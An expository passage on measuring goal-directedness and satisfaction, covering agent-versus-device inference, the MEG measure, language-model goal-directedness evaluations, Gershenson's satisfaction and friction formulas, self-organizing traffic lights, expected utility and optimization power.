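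Sutton does not always leave it to the observer to decide whether a system has a goal. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, excerpted in *what is intelligence?*, he says that large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), have no goals. Patel suggests that predicting the next token is their goal, and Sutton replies that it isn't, because predicting a text does not change the world. That is a good objection to Patel's suggestion, but on Sutton's own definition, a language model has a goal for any observer who understands it better by its outcomes than by its mechanism, and hardly anyone can predict what such a model will do from its billions of numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person operating it asks what it was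 trying to do.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system an agent if a goal describes it better, and a device if a rule from inputs to outputs does. Their test runs as follows:

1. Record everything the system observes and does.
2. List the possible devices, and calculate how probable the recorded actions would be on average if the system were one of them.
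3. List the possible goals. For each, work out the best actions, suppose that the system takes them most of the time and errs at some unknown rate, and again average the probabilities.
4. Treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely beforehand, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability from steps 2 and 3.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move, yet it could follow any of about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. The table gives the surprise of each description, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actions, so lower is better. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the description with lower surprise by about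 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

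The direct route favours the agent description by about 900 to 1. The clumsy route favours it by roughly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led to it. So a system can pursue a goal badly and still give strong evidence of pursuing it. An observer using Gershenson's definition can therefore assign a goal without first checking that σ is high. If a high σ were required, every system would be good at whatever goal it was assigned.

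The verdicts depend on the two lists. "It wants to stay close to the walls" might describe the wall-follower quite well, but it was not among the four permitted goals. In another run, the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. When goals had to stay fixed, the agent description had a surprise of 92.1 and lost to the device description, which had a surprise of 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent description had a surprise of 30.3 for the same movements and won easily.

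Orseau and colleagues considered sparing the observer a choice by listing every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. This limits the evidence for an agent, because a device can contain a planner, so "work out the best route to the blue balloon and follow it" also describes a device. That description is longer than the agent description only by the fixed length of the planner, and the evidence for an agent can never grow beyond that amount. They suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so now everything may look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. The observer is then adjusting the penalties until the answers look right, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

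### Measuring in bits how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a system's goal-directedness as how well we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. This measures how far the system pursues the goal and does not require a list of rival mechanisms. They express the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the goal favours.

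In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right with equal probability. The mouse smells where the cheese is and steps left or right. The observer first draws a causal model in which the cheese's position affects the step, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. The observer then proposes a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to say what a mouse with this goal would do, without assuming that it is any good at getting what it wants. For every average utility that a mouse could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. They choose the most random one because anything more regular would build in a further assumption, such as a preference for the left. In a single choice, these policies give each action a probability proportional to

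exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β stands for how rational the mouse is. At β = 0 it steps at random. As β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the cheese. The observer uses the β that predicts the real mouse best, and compares the predictions with random guessing:

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_m(D | observations) − log 1/n ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. D is a decision, n is the number of options, π is the system's real policy, and π_m is a model policy. The maximum is over all the model policies, and the sum is over all the system's decisions.

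If a mouse turns towards the cheese in 90 per cent of its choices, the best β is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which gives the correct step a probability of 0.9. A forecaster who uses this model has a surprise of 0.15 bits when the mouse steps towards the cheese and 3.32 bits when it does not, for an average of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. A forecaster who guesses at random always has a surprise of 1 bit, so supposing that the mouse wants cheese reduces the average surprise by 0.53 bits per choice. Over twenty choices the reduction would typically total about 10.6 bits, or odds of around 1,600 to 1 in favour of this model over one in which the mouse steps at random. MacDermott and colleagues work out the case of 80 per cent and get 0.19 in natural logarithms, which is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

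"Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that its measure, MEG, has several properties that such a measure should have. MEG does not change if the observer doubles every utility. If the utilities were plugged directly into the standard method of inverse reinforcement learning, doubling them would make a mouse that behaves optimally seem more goal-directed. MEG is also zero when behaviour is random and when a system's actions cannot affect the goal. The result for actions that cannot affect the goal agrees with Sutton's reply to Patel.

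A mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, since knowing about the cheese predicts its steps equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. For Gershenson's purposes, an observer has to do this, because otherwise the thermostat with crossed wires will count as pursuing a comfortable room.

If the observer lets the utility depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it can again be assigned the trivial goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards something outside the system, such as where the cheese ends up. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. Penalising complicated utility functions is another possible remedy, though Armstrong and Mindermann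 give reason to doubt that it would be enough by itself.

When the observer has no particular goal in mind, a program can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues measured scores for both a stated goal and a goal found by search in a small grid world, where a walker tries to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as the walker took more random steps. They then made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The walker still played perfectly, but its score for the stated goal fell because more policies would have done well, which made success weaker evidence that the walker was pursuing the goal. The score from the search stayed high. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted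 its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

The goal that best predicts a system's behavior may not be the one the system is pursuing. The measure also has trouble separating ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a result only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the result. For example, someone who saves to buy a house will score at least as high for increasing her bank balance as for buying the house. To find out which she wants, an observer would have to break the link between saving and getting the house and see whether she keeps saving, as in the experiments that Kenton and colleagues propose.

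MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it does not lower the mouse's score even though the reflex "turn towards the stronger smell" predicts its behaviour exactly as well as the goal "get the cheese". A thermostat that always switches the right way would get the highest possible score. An observer who thinks reflexes should not count also needs the comparison in *Agents and Devices*, and has to accept that it depends on lists.

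### Mice with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge these measures with a series of odd cases. In one, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but the grid contains none, so no strategy is better than any other and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone that wants cheese. The stone cannot move, so it does as well as it can. In a third, the cheese is replaced by a black hole, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes.

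MacDermott and colleagues show that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so the mouse in a grid without cheese and the stone both score zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any system could get in that grid, so it does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues already describe their measure as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

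The formula also gives zero for the black hole, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is harder because a modeller could say that the mouse's choice does affect which path it takes to the same fate. Even on that description, if every policy attains the same utility, the most random policy that attains it is to step at random, so the supposed goal predicts the mouse's steps no better than chance.

A more serious problem is how finely to specify the goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow, or if the cheese's protein were removed? In general, Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a system that pursues a goal with certain conditions from one that pursues the same goal with one more condition.

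An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by finding a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If the mouse can choose between bread and cheese, for example, hunger alone doesn't explain a preference for cheese. There is always another condition to test, so it is reasonable to stop at the coarsest goal that predicts behavior as well as its refinements do in the situations of interest.

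Even then, two goals that fit the behaviour equally well can give different satisfaction scores. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the difference between winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. A player may play every point the same way whichever goal she has. If she wins narrowly, her σ is 1 for the first goal and perhaps 0.5 for the second. An observer can't tell which score is right by measuring how well each goal predicts her play, but could ask her which goal she had.

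In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same moment. If they compete, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or may just be bad at following a scent. To interpret one mouse's move, an observer needs a theory of what that mouse expects the other to do, including what the other expects of it. Game theorists have methods for this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their cases that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The cases about the two mice and how fine-grained the goals are support this conclusion better than those about the stone and the black hole.

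### Unable or unwilling

A system may fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) object that AI researchers often equate goal-directedness with performance, which arguably reflects ability more than goal-directedness. They define a model's goal-directedness as its tendency to use its abilities towards the goal it is given, and they measure those abilities separately.

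"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tests models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four main tasks with toy blocks, which require gathering information, mental effort and carrying out plans. Each task divides into parts. The paper first tests a model on the parts alone, then calculates how well a system with those abilities would do on the whole task if it used them fully, and compares this with the model's actual performance. One part is to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, where taking more measurements gives a better estimate. Most models did this reasonably well when it was their only task, but much worse when it was a step in a larger one.

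Such a comparison could yield a score. Suppose a model picks out the tallest of five blocks 90 per cent of the time when that is its only task, but only 55 per cent of the time while building a tower. A random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The model's score is then (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5, meaning that it used half of the advantage over chance that its ability gives it. A weaker model that finds the tallest block 40 per cent of the time in both settings would get full marks for goal-directedness, even though it would build a worse tower.

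Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and distinct from its performance, and motivational prompts changed it only moderately. These were models from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are. The method should stay useful for longer, but it has a weakness. Keeping several things in mind at once is also an ability, and a model that lacks it will do worse on the whole task even if it is fully goal-directed. Similarly, an office worker who adds up columns perfectly in a quiet room but makes mistakes when the phone keeps ringing may still care about getting the total right.

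The gap between what a system can do and what it does still helps an observer assign it a goal. If a system can measure blocks accurately but doesn't, "build the tallest tower" is probably an incomplete account of what it is doing, and "finish quickly" may be a better one. Rajcic and Søgaard add that this approach could handle their stone example, because nobody would expect much of a system with no abilities.

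### Wrong goal or wrong beliefs

A system can also fail because it has a false belief, even when it has the right goal. In an example from Levine, a drone that is supposed to deliver a pizza sets it down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the destination.

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of the condition, tells the agent that probability, and watches for when the agent switches treatments. Suppose treatment A helps only patients with the condition, treatment B helps only those without it, and the agent switches to A once the probability passes 25 per cent. At that point it must consider the two equally good. If it wants to cure as many patients as possible, it must believe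 that A cures three times as large a share of patients with the condition as B cures of patients without it. But it would switch at the same point if it thought A and B equally effective and cared three times as much about patients with the condition. Levine points out that many pairings of beliefs and goals are compatible with the same behaviour.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They showed it text maps of grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. On average, 97 per cent of its steps were optimal on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in grids without walls, but a third of its steps were wrong in the most maze-like ones.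 Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its accuracy.

Arghal and colleagues also added objects that look like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its walks, and three quarters of its wrong steps were towards it. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. They suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. "Reach the goal square" therefore describes the model well but not quite completely, and an observer who tested it only in grids without keys would have missed this.

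To read the model's beliefs about the grid, the researchers trained a small neural network to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about its next step. The network was right about 70 per cent of the time. The recovered maps usually showed the goal in roughly the right place, but the walls were less reliable. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistakes on the real grid were correct moves on the recovered map.

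Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. There are only four possible moves, and where walls are few, two of them are often equally good, so some mistakes would count as correct even on an unrelated map. Overall, the real grid also predicted slightly more of the model's steps than the recovered map did, about 87 per cent compared with 83. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they had to choose a single position for a goal that the model had located only roughly. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more steps than the real grid did, though extra candidates also make it easier for a step to count as correct.

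Rajcic and Søgaard had less success identifying goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to identify the task from each network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They did no better than chance, and argue that networks can realise the same goal in too many different ways. Arghal and colleagues had an easier problem because they already knew the goal and were looking for the model's representation of its location.

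They also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity to match a grid in which the goal, or the model itself, was somewhere else. Altering a single layer at the points where they had read the maps had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model answered. The maps they recovered may therefore be a by-product, and the model may choose its steps in some other way.

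## Turning a goal into a satisfaction score

Two observers can agree that a thermostat's goal is to hold a room at 20 °C and still score it differently. Suppose one thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C for nine hours of a ten-hour night and lets it fall to 10 °C for the last hour, while another keeps it at 18.5 °C all night. An observer who measures the fraction of hours within a degree of 20 °C gives the first thermostat 0.9 and the second 0. An observer who deducts 0.1 from a perfect score of 1 for each degree of error, and averages over the night, gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.85.

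The definition in *Intelligence as Information Processing* does not specify which of these scores to use. Gershenson's earlier methodology for designing self-organizing systems includes formulas for combining the satisfaction of many parts, measuring how much the parts obstruct one another, and adding up satisfaction over time. But all of these formulas require the user to supply a σ for each part.

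### From the parts to the whole

Gershenson writes the satisfaction of a system as a function of the satisfaction of its n elements:

σ_sys = f(σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ, w₀, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

Here σ₁ is the satisfaction of the first element and w₁ is how much that element counts. The bias w₀ is a constant that does not depend on any element, and f is any function that combines these numbers into one between 0 and 1. If the elements are all alike, Gershenson sets w₀ to 0 and every other weight to 1/n, which makes σ_sys the average satisfaction of the elements. A system of four drivers with satisfactions of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then has a satisfaction of 0.7.

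Gershenson (2007), in *Design and Control of Self-organizing Systems*, adds that the average is right only if the elements also interact linearly, so that their effects add up. Otherwise f may be quite different. For example, if the four drivers are a convoy that has to arrive together, the system's score is probably closer to 0.1, the slowest driver's score.

Gershenson says that the weights are determined "tautologically". An element's weight is its importance to the system's satisfaction, and that importance is how much the satisfaction depends on the element. The formula therefore fits any system and can't be used by itself to predict anything. He counts this generality as an advantage, but the formula is informative only when someone estimates f and the weights from evidence.

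One way to do so is what he calls lesioning, which means removing or altering an element and measuring the change in σ_sys. Biologists study genes and nervous systems this way. In an invented example, a factory delivers 80 per cent of its orders on time, and one of its machines meets 60 per cent of its own production target. Stopping that machine cuts on-time deliveries to 50 per cent. The machine's σ has fallen by 0.6 and the factory's by 0.3, so if f is a weighted sum, the machine's weight is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

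Lesioning one element at a time works badly when elements can replace each other. If a factory has two pumps and either can do the whole job, stopping one changes nothing, so each pump gets a weight of 0, although stopping both would halt production. The observer has to try lesioning combinations of elements, and 20 elements have over a million combinations. Lesioning also requires a way to measure σ_sys without using f, such as counting late orders. If the observer can only get σ_sys by averaging the elements, the experiment will return the weights she put in.

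### Friction

Gershenson measures the friction that element i causes in the rest of the system by

φ_i = (−Δσ_i − Δσ_sys (n − 1)) / n

where Δσ_i is the change in the element's own satisfaction and Δσ_sys is the change in the system's. Friction runs from −1 to 1, and negative friction is synergy.

Suppose four drivers with equal weights meet at a junction. One pushes in and gains 0.2, and the other three lose 0.2 each. The system's satisfaction changes by (0.2 − 0.6)/4 = −0.1, so the friction is (−0.2 + 0.1 × 3)/4 = 0.025.

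Gershenson describes friction as one element's gain causing a greater loss to others, but his formula is stricter. If a driver gains 0.2 and the other three lose 0.1 each, their total loss of 0.3 exceeds the gain. But σ_sys falls by only 0.025, so φ is (−0.2 + 0.075)/4, or about −0.03, which counts as synergy. The driver's gain enters the formula twice, once directly and once through σ_sys, so with equal weights the others have to lose more than twice what the driver gains before φ becomes positive.

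The formula can also count a helpful act as friction. If a driver gives up 0.2 to let the other three gain 0.1 each, σ_sys rises by 0.025, but φ is still positive, at about +0.03. Gershenson can hardly have meant this, since he lists altruism among the ways to increase synergy. An observer can measure a driver's effect on the others by adding up the changes in their satisfaction, which are −0.6, −0.3 and +0.3 in the three cases.

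The idea of friction is more useful than the formula. Gershenson (2019), in *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a "slower-is-faster" effect, in which a system does worse because its parts try to do better. When people in a panic all rush for the exit, they get out later than if they had walked. Passengers in the Mexico City metro used to push onto trains before others could get off. Gershenson and his colleagues didn't need a number for φ to address this, only a good guess about where people were in each other's way. In December 2016, they put up signs at one station that showed roughly where the doors would open and asked people to leave space for those getting off. Passengers also began to queue, which nobody had asked them to do. Gershenson calls the trial a success, and the metro has since put up the signs at several other busy stations.

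### Dependence and time

The dependence of an element on its system, which the example of the ant and its colony illustrated, is

ε = σ_i − σ̃_i

where σ̃_i is the element's satisfaction when it is alone, and the integration of the system is

τ = (1/n) Σ ε_i

Dependence and integration both run from −1 to 1. If three partners in a firm have dependences of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.1, the firm's integration is their average, 0.4. This is positive, but the third partner would do better alone. Gershenson says the system has "enslaved" such an element. The average does not reveal this, so an observer should also look at the separate dependences.

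For satisfaction that changes slowly, Gershenson adds it up over an interval of length Δt:

∫ σ_i dt, from t to t + Δt

The total grows with the length of the interval, so the observer has to divide it by Δt to get a score between 0 and 1. The choice of interval can also determine whether an action appears to help or hurt. Suppose a city's traffic would score 0.8 if nobody repaired the roads, and that repairs would lower the score to 0.5 for two weeks and raise it to 0.9 afterwards. Over four weeks, the repairs reduce the total from 3.2 to 2.8. Over ten weeks, they increase it from 8 to 8.2. The totals are equal at eight weeks, and the formula doesn't specify whether the interval should be shorter or longer than that.

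### Traffic lights that count cars

Gershenson applies these ideas most fully to traffic lights. A car's goal is to travel as fast as possible, and its σ depends on its average speed and its average wait at red lights. σ is 1 if the car always drives as fast as allowed and never has to stop, and 0 if it stops forever. The city's σ depends on the averages for all cars and on the percentage of cars standing still. Gershenson gives no formula for combining speed with waiting, and he reports the measures separately in his experiments.

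Gershenson, in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*, a study from 2005, simulated a city in which ten streets cross ten others. Each junction follows a simple rule:

1. At every time step, add the number of cars approaching or waiting at the red light to a counter.
2. When the counter reaches a threshold, switch the lights and set the counter back to zero.

Gershenson used a threshold of 41, so a single car has to wait 41 steps, but ten cars need to wait only five. A lone car therefore tends to wait until others join it, and a large enough group turns the light green before reaching it. The groups leave gaps between them, which cars on the crossing streets can use. No junction has information about what is happening at the others. Gershenson discovered the rule through a programming error he made while testing something else.

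He then required each light to stay green for at least 20 steps and to avoid cutting off the last few cars of a group about to cross. He compared the results with two kinds of fixed timing. In one, all the lights in the city switched in step. In the other, the lights produced a "green wave", so that a car setting off south or east would find the next lights green.

In the more realistic of his two simulations, cars drove in four directions, sometimes turned at junctions and left the city at its edges. With both refinements, the average speed was 30 per cent higher than with fixed timing, half as many cars were standing still, and the average wait was a seventh as long. Since all three measures improved, σ would improve under almost any way an observer might combine them.

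Without the refinements, the rule gave the best results when there were few cars but the worst in heavy traffic, behind even lights with random timing. The counters filled so quickly that the lights kept switching, and cars had to stop each time a light turned yellow. The refined rule worked better, but in the simpler simulation, where no car ever left the city, groups of waiting cars sometimes stretched back to the previous junction and blocked it. At the highest densities, switching all the lights in step worked best.

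The realistic simulation avoided most of these jams partly because new cars could enter only when there was room. Gershenson notes that a real city would have queues of cars waiting to get in, which his statistics leave out. If the system ends at the edge of the city, traffic lights can improve its σ by keeping cars outside.

### Later tests and what they scored

In *Self-organizing Traffic Lights*, Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe tested the refined rule in a more detailed simulation of the Wetstraat, a busy one-way avenue in Brussels, using traffic counts from 2004. They scored each trip by its waiting time, defined as the trip's duration minus the shortest possible duration. Compared with the avenue's existing green wave, the rule cut average waiting time by half but total trip time by only a quarter, since about a minute of driving was unavoidable. They reported results for the best settings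 they had found for their rule but did not adjust the green wave, which probably overstates the rule's advantage somewhat. However, the rule also outperformed the green wave over a wide range of other settings.

In *Self-organizing urban transportation systems*, Gershenson (2009) describes a version for heavy traffic. A green light turns red if a car is stopped just beyond it, and both lights turn red if both ways out of a junction are blocked. In simulation, this prevented gridlock unless the junctions were already blocked at the start. He compared the traffic flow with what a single junction could handle with no neighbours to coordinate with, and flow in the simulated city came close to this at every density. Such a comparison gives σ a natural maximum, because a score of 1 means that better coordination could not help.

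Other researchers compare programs that learn to control traffic lights against the counting rule. In *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), two learning methods did worse than the rule on real traffic data, and a newly proposed one did better. *Back to Basics* (2021) extends the rule to junctions with more than two phases.

Su and Deng (2026), in *LightSim*, tested a simplified relative of the rule, which keeps a light green while cars are approaching it. How well it did depended a lot on the score. On a main road with five junctions, the simplified rule let 4,454 vehicles through in an hour, only 2 per cent more than the 4,354 with fixed timing, but it cut the average delay from about 25 seconds to about 1. On a grid of 16 junctions, it let slightly fewer vehicles through than fixed timing in one simulator and slightly more in another. In a further test on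 such a grid, it let the fewest vehicles through of six methods, but a different method scored lowest on a reward that penalizes queues.

Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026), in *Slower but Faster*, found an even clearer disagreement between scores. They simulated two newer kinds of self-organizing lights, which generally beat fixed timing, and also replaced the lights with roundabouts. On a regular grid, they compared roundabouts at a speed limit of 40 km/h with one of the newer kinds of lights at 50 km/h. Cars had shorter delays with the roundabouts, but their trips took longer. A car's delay is the extra time it takes compared with driving freely at the speed limit, so a lower limit makes the trip longer without adding to the delay. A city could therefore eliminate almost all measured delay by lowering the limit to walking pace. Dailisan and colleagues count the time cars spend waiting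 to enter the network, which Gershenson's statistics left out, but their average covers only cars that finish their trips.

All of these results come from simulations. Cools and colleagues wrote that they were planning a pilot study with real traffic, and that Britain had for some time used a similar method at isolated junctions. Smith, Barlow and colleagues, in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, describe a field test of Surtrac, a different decentralized system that plans each junction's timing as a scheduling problem. After Surtrac was installed at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012, travel time fell by 26 per cent and time spent idling at red lights by 40 per cent, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. This is good evidence that local control can work on real streets, but not that Gershenson's rule would do as well.

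### Expected utility and reward

Decision theorists usually score an option by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a person's preferences can be represented by numerical scores. Suppose someone can compare any two gambles, never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and regards no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose also that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both have the same chance of being replaced by some third outcome. Then each outcome can be given a score, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

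Unlike σ, the theory comes with a procedure for finding the numbers. If a customer is waiting for a parcel, we give the best outcome, delivery today, a utility of 1, and the worst, a lost parcel, a utility of 0. To score delivery tomorrow, we offer her a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If she has no preference when the gamble has an 80 per cent chance of delivery today, the utility of delivery tomorrow is 0.8.

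The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a temperature scale. Doubling every utility or adding 5 to each would lead to the same choices. If a goal has a best and a worst outcome, an observer can therefore rescale utility to run from 0 to 1 and use it as σ.

This approach assumes a lot about whoever has the preferences. People often violate the condition about adding a third outcome, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. A thermostat has no preferences between gambles, so its owner has to answer on its behalf, which leaves open whether the resulting σ belongs to the thermostat or to her. The procedure also gives each person a separate scale, so it cannot establish whether a gain of 0.1 means as much to one driver as to another. Gershenson has to make an assumption about this whenever he averages the satisfaction of several drivers.

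In reinforcement learning, a designer instead gives a program a reward, a number at each step, and the program learns to collect as much as it can in total. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. This is similar to Gershenson's integral of σ over time, except that the future fades gradually and has no fixed end. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now.

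The best reward for teaching a program may not be the best score for judging it. Su and Deng used different rewards to train copies of one learning program to control a traffic junction, then judged every copy by the length of its queues. The copy rewarded for short queues received a total penalty of 25,099, while another, rewarded for evening out the traffic before and after the junction, received only 16,762.

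### Optimization power

In a 2008 essay, *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a score that needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. The observer takes the outcome that the system achieved and works out what share of all possible outcomes are at least as good:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

If the share is one in 1,024, the system has 10 bits of optimization power. A combination lock with ten switches has 1,024 settings. If only one setting opens the lock, a system that finds it has achieved 10 bits. If the lock opens when at least nine switches are right, 11 settings work, and finding one of them achieves about 6.5 bits. The bits measure how rare an outcome at least this good is, and a system may need more or less information than that to reach it.

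This score doesn't require knowing how much better one outcome is than another, which is an advantage when nobody knows. For the same reason, the score can be high when little is at stake. For example, someone who finds the best of 1,024 nearly identical parking spaces gets 10 bits.

The difficult part is counting the possible outcomes. If an observer treats every room temperature from 0 to 40 °C as equally likely, ending up within a degree of 20 °C scores about 4.3 bits. If she widens the range to between −20 and 60 °C, the same result scores 5.3 bits. A better approach is to ask what would happen without the thermostat. But if the room would then never get near 20 °C, the share of outcomes that meet the goal is zero and the score is infinite, so the observer needs a baseline in which success is unlikely but possible.

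A lucky outcome can also score many bits. The winner of a lottery with 16 million tickets gets about 24, so one success is weak evidence of ability. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck, but it again requires deciding how much better one outcome is than another.

### Changing the scale

Suppose system A always scores 0.49, and system B scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. On average, B leads by 0.50 to 0.49. If we replace every score with its square root, the new scores still run from 0 to 1 and put every outcome in the same order, but A now leads by 0.70 to 0.50.

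The choice of scale can change whether an agent counts as intelligent. If B is the baseline and A is what happens with the agent, the agent has lowered the average σ on the first scale and raised it on the second. Gershenson's definition of σ doesn't specify which scale is right.

The traffic measures have the same problem. Suppose two cars each travel one kilometre, one at 20 km/h and the other at 60 km/h. Their average speed is 40 km/h and their average trip takes two minutes. If both travel at 35 km/h instead, the average speed falls, but so does the average trip time, to about 1.7 minutes. A planner who scores speed would therefore prefer different traffic lights from one who scores time, though both want cars to arrive sooner.

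Optimization power avoids the problem for a single outcome because it depends only on the ranking. But when scores are averaged over several outcomes, the choice of scale can change which system comes out ahead. Suppose one system always achieves exactly 2 bits, meaning it does better than three quarters of the possible outcomes. Another achieves 10 bits half the time and the worst possible outcome, worth 0 bits, the other half. The second system has the higher average in bits, 5 to 2, but the first beats a larger share of the possible outcomes on average, 0.75 to 0.50.

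The choice of scale matters when an observer averages satisfaction over possible outcomes, hours, parts or test situations. If she only compares one certain outcome with another, any scale that preserves their ranking gives the same answer about whether σ rose. Gershenson's formulas for friction, dependence and integration all add or subtract satisfactions, so they require a scale on which a step of 0.1 means the same everywhere.

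If one system reaches every level of success at least as often as another, and some levels more often, it has the higher average however the observer stretches the scale. Neither system A nor system B meets this condition, because A reaches 0.4 more often and B reaches 0.6 more often. The observer then has to ask what the scores are for, perhaps by offering someone with a stake in the goal a choice between a certain 0.49 and a coin toss between 0 and 1. An animal that will die if it goes a day without food needs the certain 0.49, while a chess player who has to win her last game to take the tournament should prefer the coin toss to a safe draw.

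## Checking that information processing raised the score

Under Gershenson's definition, only gains that come from transforming information count, so an observer who has chosen a boundary, a goal and a score must still check whether information processing produced the result. A high score can have other causes, since an animal may eat well because it is lucky, strong enough to search everywhere, or surrounded by food.

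### Four patches and a cue

In an invented example, food lies each morning in one of four patches, all equally likely, and an agent has time to visit only one. Its σ is the share of days on which it eats. A cue, such as a scent, points to the right patch with probability 0.7 and to each of the other patches with probability 0.1. An agent that follows the cue eats on 70 per cent of days, and one that chooses at random eats on 25 per cent.

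Before the cue arrives, the uncertainty about the food is 2 bits. Afterwards it is

H(food | cue) = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.36 bits

so the cue carries about 0.64 bits of mutual information.

An observer who sees an agent eating on 70 per cent of days can't yet conclude that it uses the cue. To find out, she can record the cues for a few weeks and then present them in random order. The agent still gets a cue every morning, and each patch is cued as often as before, but the cue now carries no information about the food. If σ drops to 0.25, the agent's whole advantage over blind choice came from that information.

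Scrambling the cue is a good test because it doesn't affect agents that succeed for other reasons. An agent strong enough to visit all four patches eats every day whatever the cue, and so does an agent in a place where every patch has food. Repeating the trial makes luck an unlikely explanation. Over 20 days, an agent that follows the cue eats 14 times on average, while a blind agent has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of eating at least 14 times.

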